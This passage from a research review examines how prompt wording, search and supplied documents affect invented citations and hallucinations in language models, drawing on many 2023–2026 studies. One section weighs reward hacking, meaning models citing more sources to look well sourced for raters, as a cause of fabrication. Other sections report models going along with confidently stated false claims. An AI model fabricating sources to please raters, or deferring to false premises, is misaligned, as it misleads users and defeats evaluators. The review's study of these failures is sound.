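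Asking for two citations increased fabrication most on questions about well-known sources, where the models had the best chance of being right. This is likely because each of these questions concerns one source, so a model that recalls it correctly still has to find a second and may invent one. For nonexistent sources, asking for a longer answer increased fabrication even more than asking for citations did, perhaps because it is hard to write three paragraphs about an imaginary paper without adding details. These comparisons use raw rates, however, and Naboulsi draws no conclusion from the reversal.

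None of the four prompts both asked for citations and allowed the model to be uncertain. That combination would interest people who need references, but its effect cannot be predicted from the separate results. In the experiments by Ivgi and colleagues, a sentence asking for certainty did not help when the prompt still required 25 items.

### What counting citations leaves out

This study counts an answer as clean if it includes an invented court outcome but no citation, or if it cites a real paper for a claim that isn't in the paper. Naboulsi had planned to count the second kind separately, but the judging model's instructions didn't include that category. The experiment therefore can't show whether answers without citations contain fewer invented claims.

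Asking for citations could reduce or increase the number of false claims in an answer. A model that tries to recall sources might stay closer to what it has learned about the subject, or it might build its claims around papers that don't exist. To find out, researchers would have to split the answers to prompts with and without the request into separate claims and check them, as they have done with biographies. A false claim with a false citation may also be easier to catch than one with no citation, because a reader who looks up the source will discover that something is wrong.

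Naboulsi's questions are about particular papers and rulings, so two thirds of the answers contained a citation even when the prompt was the question alone. Naboulsi therefore measured the effect of demanding two formatted citations on questions that often draw one anyway. Everyday questions draw few citations unless the user asks for them, so the same demand could raise the number of invented citations from almost nothing.

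### Ten models with and without references

Naser's March 2026 audit of ten commercial models includes 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for references. The prompts told the models to explain a subject such as base isolation, a way of protecting buildings from earthquakes. None of the answers contained a citation that Naser's software could recognise. Naser concludes that models do not cite sources unless asked, and that the request to cite causes all of the fabrication.

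The first part of that conclusion doesn't follow, because the system prompt said "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the question repeated the ban. The result shows that the models obeyed. When Naboulsi's prompts neither requested nor banned citations, models often cited anyway. A ban evidently prevents invented citations, but the audit did not check the explanations for invented facts, so the same gap remains.

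The prompts that asked for references told the models to "Only cite papers you are confident exist" but also to list at least eight papers, and these two instructions can conflict. The models mostly followed the second. More than half of the references they gave from memory had no confirmed match, whether the prompt asked for foundational or recent work. Because every request contained both instructions, the audit can't show whether the instruction about confidence helped.

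Naser reports that the share of references without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate check using web search, 71 of 75 near matches were genuine papers. If near matches count as real, the range shrinks to between 9% and 24%, and the share for all models together falls from 42% to 17%.

Even the corrected ranking is a poor measure of how well the models remember papers. In another part of the audit, each model chose five papers from a list of real ones, and the totals seem to include those choices. That would explain why the overall rate is lower than the rates for references from memory. The number of responses suggests that each model did about 600 of these tasks, which would add about 3,000 real references to its total. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references in all, so its rate may be low because it listed few papers from memory.

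Repeating a request is an easy way to decide which references to check first, though it doesn't replace looking them up. In the audit, Naser ran each request three times. Of the references that a model gave in at least two runs, 89% had a confirmed match, compared with 29% of those that it gave in only one. Agreement between models was also a useful sign, as 96% of the titles given by three or more models had a match, compared with 17% of those given by a single model. Many models may have learned the one correct form of a real title, while an invented title tends to come out differently each time. If these figures include papers from the supplied lists, they overstate how well the method works, because all the models were choosing from the same lists.

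### Rewarded for looking sourced, or doing as told

Two explanations could account for what Naboulsi found in post-trained models. The first is that training rewards answers that look well sourced. A rater who doesn't look up the references can't tell an invented one from a real one, so a model could score higher by citing more, whether or not the sources exist. This would be a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to represent.

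The second explanation doesn't depend on such a reward. A model that has learned to follow instructions gives two citations when asked for two, and makes up any it can't recall. The longer-answer control can't rule this out, because it tests the effect of length, not the effect of following instructions.

There is good evidence that ordinary users like citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people comparing two answers by models with web search. They tended to prefer the answer with more citations. In a smaller sample, citations unrelated to the claim were almost as strongly associated with winning as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a similar pattern in votes on literature reviews, including one case in which the number of citations almost decided the result.

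Experts are more selective about citations. *SciArena* (2025) reports that voters on its platform, where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that supported the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of those comparisons and found that the researchers preferred more varied sources but fewer citations overall. An answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win if its lead in citations over the other answer was one standard deviation larger. Because the analysis held the variety of sources constant, this result at least partly reflects a dislike of citing the same works repeatedly, and adding a new source might still help.

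Hou and colleagues also tested Skywork-Critic-70B, a model that its developers trained to judge answers in place of human raters. It penalised a high number of citations much more than the researchers did, by 12.8 points. Training a model against such a judge would discourage it from adding many references, so the reward explanation depends on who or what does the rating. As far as the studies show, the developers of the models in Naboulsi's experiment did not use any of these votes. The votes also concern citations that models took from search results or supplied documents, so they aren't evidence that raters favour invented ones.

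Naboulsi built a simple artificial rater that compared answers using only surface features of their citations, such as their number, their format and how plausible the authors' names looked. It chose the final OLMo model's answer over the base model's in 86% of cases. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance. A rater who counted sources would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. The experiment does not show whether any developer's raters behave this way.

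The training stages provide better clues. Averaged over the three original families and all four prompts, the share of answers with a fabricated citation was 7% in the base models, 33% after training on example answers, 47% after training on preferences, and 47% in the final releases. Most of the increase therefore came before training on preferences, as one would expect if learning to follow instructions is the main cause. But training on preferences also raised the number of citations per answer from 0.85 to 1.36. That fits a reward for looking sourced, though the training may simply have made the answers longer.

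One prediction of the reward explanation failed. Naboulsi expected post-training to increase fabrication most on obscure sources, where a real citation exists but is hard to recall. Fabrication also rose on well-known sources, and across twelve checkpoints the increase was not reliably steeper for obscure ones. That test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen checkpoints the chance was 83%, and the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

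The two explanations can both be partly true, and only an experiment that changes the reward during training can separate them. Researchers could train several copies of one base model on the same example answers, then reward one copy for the number of citations it gives, without checking whether they exist, and another only for following instructions unrelated to citations. If a request for sources increased fabrication equally in both copies, following instructions would be enough to explain the increase. If the first copy fabricated more while following instructions equally well, the reward for looking sourced would have had its own effect.

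### Rewarding citations that exist

A student project at Stanford University changed the reward, though not in a way that settles the question. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, took the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B and trained it further on 1,479 questions about COVID-19. A program looked up every reference and scored each answer as follows:

score = (real references − 2 × invented references) / all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

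An answer with no references scored −1. After training, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The number of references per answer hardly changed, so the model supplied 71% more real ones. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. A made-up DOI is risky under this reward because it may lead to a different paper.

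The improvement shows that the model could recall more real sources than it normally gave. Naboulsi found compatible evidence in another 8-billion-parameter model, the final Tülu 3 version of Llama 3.1. Given one real and one invented citation, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations would rank them correctly about 89% of the time on questions it had not seen. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance, so the signal seems specific to citations. This result doesn't prove that the model in any sense knows which citations are false.

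Goyal's gains peaked halfway through the training, and a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better without any of it, inventing 68.5% of its references. The reward also didn't measure relevance. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model had cited a study on that subject, while the trained one cited better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. No version of the model received a reward for the number of citations alone, so the project doesn't show why the original model fabricated so much.

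Leaving aside the small penalty for uncited sentences, an answer scores 3*p* − 2, where *p* is the share of its references that are real. An answer with no references scores −1, so including them improves the score only if more than a third are real. Even at its best, the trained model got 23% right and averaged −1.31, so it would have scored higher by giving no references. It still gave almost eight per answer, perhaps because it so rarely left them out during training that there was nothing for the reward to reinforce.

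## Tying the answer to a named or supplied source

A model that must choose its own sources from memory often invents them. A prompt can instead name a source that was probably in the model's training data, supply a document and require quotations from it, or tell the model to search and cite the pages it finds.

These requirements guard against different failures. A model may cite a source that doesn't exist, such as a report on an inquiry that never took place. Or it may cite a real source that doesn't support the claim, such as an inquiry report that doesn't contain the wind speed attributed to it. The table shows one request written in each way and the failures that each version still allows.

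| Requirement | Request | Invented source? | Real source that doesn't support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named source, from memory | "Why did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse? Answer according to Wikipedia." | No, because the user chose it | Yes, and the answer gives the reader no passage to check |
| Supplied document | "Copy out, word for word, the passages in the report below that give causes of the collapse. Answer only from them. If there are none, say so." | No, if the model cites only the report | Yes, but the quotations make it quick to check |
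| Search | "Search the web for why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. Link each claim to a page you opened." | Yes, in a minority of links | Yes, often |

### Answering "according to Wikipedia"

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, took the idea from journalists' practice of attributing statements to sources. A model has learned from Wikipedia and from much less careful text, so naming Wikipedia might steer it towards passages it remembers from there. They tested this by adding a sentence to ordinary questions, without giving the models a search tool.

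To measure the effect, they took every run of 25 characters in an answer, about five words, and looked it up in a copy of Wikipedia:

overlap = runs that appear exactly in Wikipedia / all runs in the answer

The table gives results for the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which had to supply an answer and an explanation. Overlap is measured on the explanation, and an answer counts as right if it matches the key exactly. For comparison, whole Wikipedia pages scored 99.9% for overlap, and random documents from a general collection of training text scored 17%, so some overlap arises by chance.

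| Sentence added to the question | Overlap, Natural Questions | Right answers, Natural Questions | Right answers, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% | 77.8% |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3% | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0% | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 26.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% |
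| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8% | 27.6% | 70.1% |

The wording that most increased overlap with Wikipedia did so by only about four points, and it changed accuracy by about one point in either direction. Naming Reddit lowered that overlap, so ChatGPT was responding to the source's name, not just to a longer prompt. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, benefited more, answering about a fifth more questions correctly on Natural Questions. The smallest models gained nothing. The approach also worked for other sources. When the prompt named the US tax code, ChatGPT's overlap with the code rose from 4.4% to 13.3%, and its accuracy on tax cases rose from 52% to 55%.

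Asking for a direct quotation lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by nearly eight points. A similar prompt that told ChatGPT to go to Wikipedia's website and find direct quotes lowered it by five. ChatGPT had no access to websites in this experiment, and exact wording is hard to produce without a text to copy from.

Overlap with Wikipedia is also an imperfect measure of truth. Weller and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand, 50 from each quarter of the overlap scale. They found hallucinations in 20% of the answers in the lowest quarter, 22% in the second, 12% in the third and 6% in the highest. Answers with more overlap therefore tended to have fewer hallucinations, but the best prompt raised ChatGPT's average overlap only from 33% to 37%, which is still in the second quarter. Familiarity may also explain part of the association, because overlap was higher on questions about people and things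 that often appear together in the training text, and models tend to know more about those.

The measure also penalizes small errors only lightly. If a model copies a 200-character sentence from Wikipedia but gets one digit of a date in the middle wrong, the error spoils 25 of the sentence's 176 runs of 25 characters, so the false sentence still scores 86%. In a cruder example from Weller and colleagues, the small model GPT-J had to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about preventing forest fires. When told to rely on Wikipedia, it answered "Only you can remember", but its explanation overlapped with Wikipedia more than it did without the instruction.

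Later work turned from prompts to training. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes a method that generates several answers to each prompt, ranks them by the same overlap score and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. Tests of the phrase itself on models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The phrase is easy to add, but the only good evidence for it comes from models that nobody uses any more and is mostly about wording, not fabrication.

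### Quoting from a supplied document

Supplying a document means the model doesn't have to remember the source. In ListQA, for example, giving models the right Wikipedia page raised scores by 34 to 65 points. Developers' advice is mostly about keeping the model's answers within the document.

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends having the model extract exact quotations first when a document is longer than 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words). In one example prompt, the model reviews a privacy policy. It lists the relevant passages word for word, or reports that it found none, then bases its analysis only on those passages and refers to them by number. In another example, the model first drafts a press release from product documents, then looks for a quotation to support each claim. It deletes any claim that has none and marks the place with empty brackets.

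OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* suggests telling the model to cite only sources it has retrieved during the current task, attach each citation to a specific claim, and label inferences as inferences. If the material is insufficient, the model should narrow its answer or say that it can't support the claim. OpenAI's guide to citation formatting recommends dividing pasted text into labelled blocks, such as paragraphs, and forbidding the model to invent labels. Software can then reject any label that matches no block. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* also recommends using placeholders where a draft lacks a name or figure, so that the model doesn't have to invent one. OpenAI's newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no advice on sources.

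None of these guides includes test results for the wordings. Controlled tests from 2025 or 2026 that compare quoting first with simply answering from the same document are also hard to find. Anthropic publishes a customer's result for Citations, a software feature that links statements to passages in supplied documents. The financial software company Endex reported that the feature cut "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0%. This figure comes from a testimonial that doesn't describe a method, it combines two kinds of problem, and it concerns a software feature rather than a prompt.

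The advice is still sensible, because a quotation is easy to check. A program can search the document for the quoted words and flag any it doesn't find. The search won't show whether a genuine quotation is relevant or has lost important context, or whether the model missed a passage. If the model overlooks an exception on page 40 of a contract and has been told to rely only on the passages it extracted, its answer will leave out the exception.

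Models don't always quote a source exactly, at least when the prompt doesn't make clear that they must. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), models drafted education plans from interview transcripts and had to report concerns in the parent's own words. The share of quotations that matched the transcript exactly was 95.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 94.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 40.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Ignoring punctuation raised the last two to 59.4%. The test used only ten transcripts, and the quotations that didn't match were not necessarily invented, since a tidied-up sentence also fails. Anyone who plans to check quotations with software should ask for them word for word, which this prompt apparently did not do.

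How much of the document the model sees also matters. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small system that writes reports with citations. The share of its cited claims that had support in the source rose from 45% when it saw 400 characters of each source to 58% when it saw 1,500. When the researchers replaced the sources it had retrieved with the correct ones, the same increase in length raised the share from 37% to 58%. Better sources therefore did not increase the share of supported claims, but showing more of each source did. A user who pastes in only an abstract or a search snippet may get guessed details with citations to a real paper.

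Tying an answer to its source is easiest with one document at a time. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each system divides the work among components, so the researchers compared a sample of each component's sentences with the material that component had received. Components that summarised or excerpted single documents made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. The mistakes include missing citations as well as unsupported statements, and the systems use different models, so the number of documents doesn't explain the entire gap. The result is still a reason to ask about each document separately before asking for a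 combined answer.

### Whether the model searches at all

Models that can search the web don't always do so. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users to four models for which web search was optional. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. An answer without links may therefore come from the model's training rather than a search.

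Instructions affected how often the models searched less than the choice of model did. Amani and colleagues swapped the published standing instructions of three OpenAI models. The older o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and 169 with those of o4-mini. The researchers did not test a user's direct request to search, which is much more explicit than a general policy on when to search.

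Searching usually made answers more accurate. On the prompts where each model had chosen to search, its average factuality score out of 5 rose from 2.81 with search disabled to 3.50 with search for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok, and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek. Claude's fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. These scores came from a language model and were within one point of human ratings only about 70% of the time, so Claude's small drop means little. Amani and colleagues also found that some claims came from search results the answer did not cite, so a claim without a link is not necessarily a fabrication.

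### Links to pages that never existed

Search reduces invented sources but doesn't eliminate them, since a model can still write an address that no search returned. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links that ten commercial systems gave when answering 100 research questions. They tried to open each link and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed a dead link as hallucinated if it had no archived copy, since a copy would show that the link had once led to a real page.

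By this standard, 3% to 13% of links were hallucinated, depending on the system, and 5% to 18% were dead for any reason. The only two deep research systems had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the combined rate, because it supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research links and 13.3% of its links were hallucinated. OpenAI's deep research system had a rate of 3.5%, lower than all but two of the models with ordinary search. The difference between the two is even larger per report, since Gemini gave 113 links on average, about 15 of them hallucinated, and OpenAI's system gave 41, with one or two hallucinated.

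Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, but one source of error inflates them. A real page counts as hallucinated if it has disappeared and the archive never saved it. Most of the systems also date from 2025 or earlier. The rates are a rough indication that a few links in every hundred lead to pages that never existed.

Software can remove nearly all dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers to 435 expert questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate tally, they still classed 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mainly because websites blocked it, though most of those pages turned out to exist. The smaller GPT-5-nano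 benefited much less. It ran the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

### Real papers with wrong details

A reference can also point to a real paper but get its details wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked models for references in BibTeX, a format that stores the author, title, journal and other details in separate fields. Each prompt gave the title and at least one author of a real paper, so the models didn't have to come up with a source. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each produced references for 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, with search switched on.

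The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Only 1.8% of all fields were fabricated, while 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right and 1.0% came from a different paper. The scoring was generous for the author field because it required only the first author's surname, which the prompt had supplied. When Rao and Callison-Burch required all the surnames, accuracy for that field fell from 91% to 80%.

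| Papers | Fields right | Page numbers right | DOIs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010 to 2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Rarely cited, 2015 to 2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 73.0% |
| From 2025 and 2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% | 52.2% |

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Memory probably helps with famous papers, but recent papers are also harder to find, since databases and search engines may not have indexed them yet. Gemini got 83.4% of fields right on recent papers, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude, so search quality seems to matter a great deal.

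The tested remedy uses a program called clibib, which looks up the paper in bibliographic databases and returns the official record. The model then uses that record to revise its first attempt. This raised the share of completely correct references from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and looked up the record in a single step. A user who needs a correct reference should ask the model to find the paper, then copy the reference from the publisher's page.

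### Real pages that don't support the claim

A working link may lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this. Fourteen models searched the web and wrote reports with citations on 130 research questions. For each cited claim, software checked whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows results for six of the models.

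| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but more than half of the claims attached to them failed the last test. A link checker would have missed these failures. Newer models were not consistently better, as Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5.

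Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain, so not every failure is a false statement. When several sentences came before a citation, their software also applied the citation to all of them, including any it wasn't meant to cover. Both choices make the results look worse. The *DeepTRACE* audit (2025) nevertheless found similarly poor results, with citation accuracy of 40% to 68% in three AI search engines and 40.3% in Gemini's deep research mode.

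Letting a model search more can leave its claims less well supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of times that two models could use their tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and stayed on topic. They suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too much material. These results make "search thoroughly and cite as many sources as you can" a risky instruction. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 instead proposes a "retrieval budget", under which the model starts with one broad search and searches again only if something it needs is missing. That rule fits these results, but OpenAI gives no test of it.

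Hirsch and colleagues tested a change of wording against this failure in AI-Q. There, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the main component, which assembles the report from other components' notes. About 31% of that component's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were problems such as missing or incomplete citations. The researchers told the component to avoid information that had no citation, and also replaced the notes with raw excerpts from the sources. Together, the changes increased by 5% the share of claims that their citations supported, without making the reports worse in other respects. The improvement is small compared with the number of errors, and the combined result doesn't show how much the instruction contributed.

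Checking citations separately after the answer is written may help more. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could judge if a cited page supports a statement in a legal document. With an ordinary prompt, models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic, and sometimes made up a reason why it supported the statement. The revised prompt instructed them to check that any quoted words appear on the page, to require support for the specific claim, and not to write that the page "expressly states" something unless it does. It also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. On hard examples, recall rose by 10 to 28 points on one dataset and by 7 to 36 on another, depending on the model.

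GPT-5 improved by 14 points on citations that included a quotation and by 11 on those that didn't, so the gain didn't come only from matching words. The experiment changed several instructions at once and tested models on checking citations rather than on writing. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, and a stricter checker may reject some good citations too.

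## Stating a claim with confidence or on authority

Users often include claims in their prompts, and some present them as certain or credit them to an expert. If a claim is false, the model may fail to correct it and may also invent evidence for it. For example, a user might write, "My teacher told me that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." If the model replies "Yes, that's true," it has failed to correct the claim but has not invented anything. If it also adds a made-up quotation from an astronaut, it has fabricated evidence. Most studies of confident wording count only the failure to correct, so they show less about fabrication than their use of the word "hallucination" suggests.

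A prompt can also take something false for granted, as when a routine coding request mentions a nonexistent package or a medical case includes a made-up test result. The studies below mostly cover claims the user states openly.

### False claims in three tones

The best-known test is part of *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard. The test gave 17 models 580 prompts in English, French or Spanish. Each prompt contained a false or unfounded claim on a subject such as conspiracy theories, alternative medicine, fictional diseases or legendary animals. The prompts expressed three levels of confidence.

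| Tone | Examples of the wording |
|---|---|
| Unsure | "Could it be true that…"; "I heard somewhere that… Do you think that's right?" |
| Confident | "Did you know that…?"; "Many people seem to agree that…" |
| Very confident | "I firmly believe that…"; "My teacher, who's extremely smart, explained to me that…" |

Three of the 17 models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged every answer, including their own, by majority vote. An answer passed if it rejected the claim, expressed uncertainty or declined to discuss the subject. It failed if it accepted the claim, whether it merely agreed or made up a supporting study.

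Ten of the 17 models did significantly worse when the user sounded confident or very confident, and the largest drop was 15%. The evidence was strongest for Qwen 2.5 Max, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini. The three Claude models, the three Llama models and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant change. Llama 4 Maverick did equally well in both conditions. The change for Llama 3.1 405B was close to significant, so it may have a small weakness.

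Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, summarises the result for Giskard as a contrast between "I've heard that" and "I'm 100% sure that" or "My teacher told me that". The experiment doesn't show what mentioning a teacher adds, because only one of the seven very confident wordings does so, and the statistical test pools all seven with the merely confident ones. All four unsure wordings also include a question, but only one of the very confident wordings does, so part of the drop may come from stating a claim instead of asking about it.

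The unsure and confident prompts may also differ in how hard their claims are. Le Jeune and colleagues compared 227 unsure prompts with 353 confident or very confident ones, so each claim can't have appeared once in every tone. A difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because every model received the same prompts and several did about equally well on both groups.

### Instructions to be brief

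Le Jeune and colleagues tested brevity separately, with 876 questions generated from satirical articles. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. In a sample wrong answer, a model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement called "Colère" (rage) between the two countries' leaders. An instruction to be brief, such as to answer "in a few words", came with 446 of the questions, and the other 430 came with a neutral instruction or none.

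Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 64%. Brevity and a confident tone often affected different models.

| | Worse when brief | No significant effect of brevity |
|---|---|---|
| **Worse with a confident tone** | Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, Grok 2, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3 (original), GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B |
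| **No significant effect of tone** | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

All three Claude models held up when users stated claims confidently but did worse when told to be brief, while Qwen 2.5 Max showed the opposite pattern. A developer who fixes one weakness therefore can't assume the other is fixed too.

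Dora suggests that a correction needs space. To correct the question about France, a model has to say that no such plan exists and perhaps explain where the story came from, whereas a model that accepts the premise can answer "Italy". This is plausible, but lack of space can't be the full explanation, because short answers like "No country has announced such a plan" or "I'm not aware of this" would also pass the test.

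An instruction to be brief might instead imply that a short factual answer exists. It might also leave the model too little text to work out that the premise is false, since the models in this first release did not reason before answering. If so, brevity should hurt reasoning models less, because they can do that work before answering. Another useful test, which Le Jeune and colleagues did not include, would be to add "If the question assumes something false, say so" to the instruction to be brief. If the scores recovered, lack of space would not be the problem.

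Brevity had the opposite effect in the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, where shorter texts were slightly more accurate. The two results are compatible because a longer biography adds facts that the model knows less well, while a reply to a false premise may need only one more sentence to be correct. Asking for a short answer is reasonable when the user wants a profile of a famous person, but riskier when the question may contain a false premise.

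The satire test comes closer to measuring fabrication than the test of tone, but it still combines different errors. Some questions have a made-up premise, and a model fails them by playing along. Such answers often contain invented details, but a model that read the original satire in training may be repeating its jokes rather than inventing anything. Other questions are serious, but the satirical source answered them with a joke, such as naming yoga as a leading cause of death. A model fails these only by repeating the joke, so it could invent a different false answer and pass.

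### Later versions of Phare

Giskard has since tested reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found them better than other models at rejecting false claims that the user stated outright (Berenstein, 2025, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*). The reasoning models had no statistically significant advantage when the falsehood was a subtle premise or part of a leading question. A model may be able to check a claim when the prompt draws attention to it, but fail to check one that the question takes for granted.

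Berenstein also reports that the newest flagship models were not significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. He doesn't break down the new results by tone or brevity, so the post doesn't show whether the 15% and 20-point drops still occur. Giskard's *Choosing safer LLMs* reports that Phare covered 71 models by July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. But the published evidence on tone and brevity still comes mainly from the 17 models in the first release, which developers have since replaced.

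### Claims that come with a citation

A user can also support a claim with a citation. The user then supplies both the answer and the source, whereas Weller and colleagues supplied only the source when they asked models to answer "according to Wikipedia".

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) used 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine from public datasets. About half were true. The prompts presented each claim both without a citation and with one that gave an author, a publication and a year. Some of the citations were real and others were fabricated. Of the seven models tested, three received the full set of prompts and four received a balanced sample of 15,000.

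Another model, Qwen3-8B, then used the correct verdict on each claim to label each response as a hallucination or not. A hallucination normally means that the tested model accepted the claim if it was false, or that it denied or distorted the claim if it was true. The label doesn't show whether the model invented any details, and the fabricated citations came from the researchers, not from the models. The results therefore measure how often models misjudged claims, not how often they fabricated information.

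The table gives error rates for the samples of 15,000. The last column shows the direction of the change when a false claim came with a fabricated citation.

| Model | True claims, no citation | True claims, fabricated citation | False claims, no citation | False claims, with fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% | Fewer errors |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% | Fewer errors |
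| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% | No clear change |

Khurana and colleagues emphasise that citations raised the error rate of all seven models, averaged across true and false claims. But fabricated citations made Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku better at rejecting false claims, by 6.5 (Claude) to 13.9 points (Llama). In the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, errors on false claims rose by up to 4.6 points.

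Khurana and colleagues also state that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but in their own figures, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors on false claims with no citation.

Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku made fewer errors on false claims when the claims came with a citation, but more errors on true ones. They seem to have become less likely to accept any claim with a citation. This is hard to describe as deference to authority, which would have led them to accept more claims of both kinds. The prestige of the publication also made no consistent difference in any model, although a model that deferred to authority should be more likely to accept a claim from a leading journal than from an obscure one.

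Some of the apparent errors on true claims may be reasonable objections to the citation. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, so a prompt might cite a medical journal for a fact about a film. If the model replied that it couldn't confirm this, the judge might label the reply a denial of the fact. This could help explain why error rates on true general-knowledge claims with fabricated citations reached 78% for Llama and 77% for Claude Haiku. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, but the ones used for general-knowledge claims were to publications on unrelated subjects.

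The position of the citation mattered more than its prestige. Openings such as "According to [source]" were the riskiest or second-riskiest format in five models, and giving only an author and year was the safest in six. Someone checking whether a claim is true would probably do better to ask about the claim alone, then ask separately whether the source supports it.

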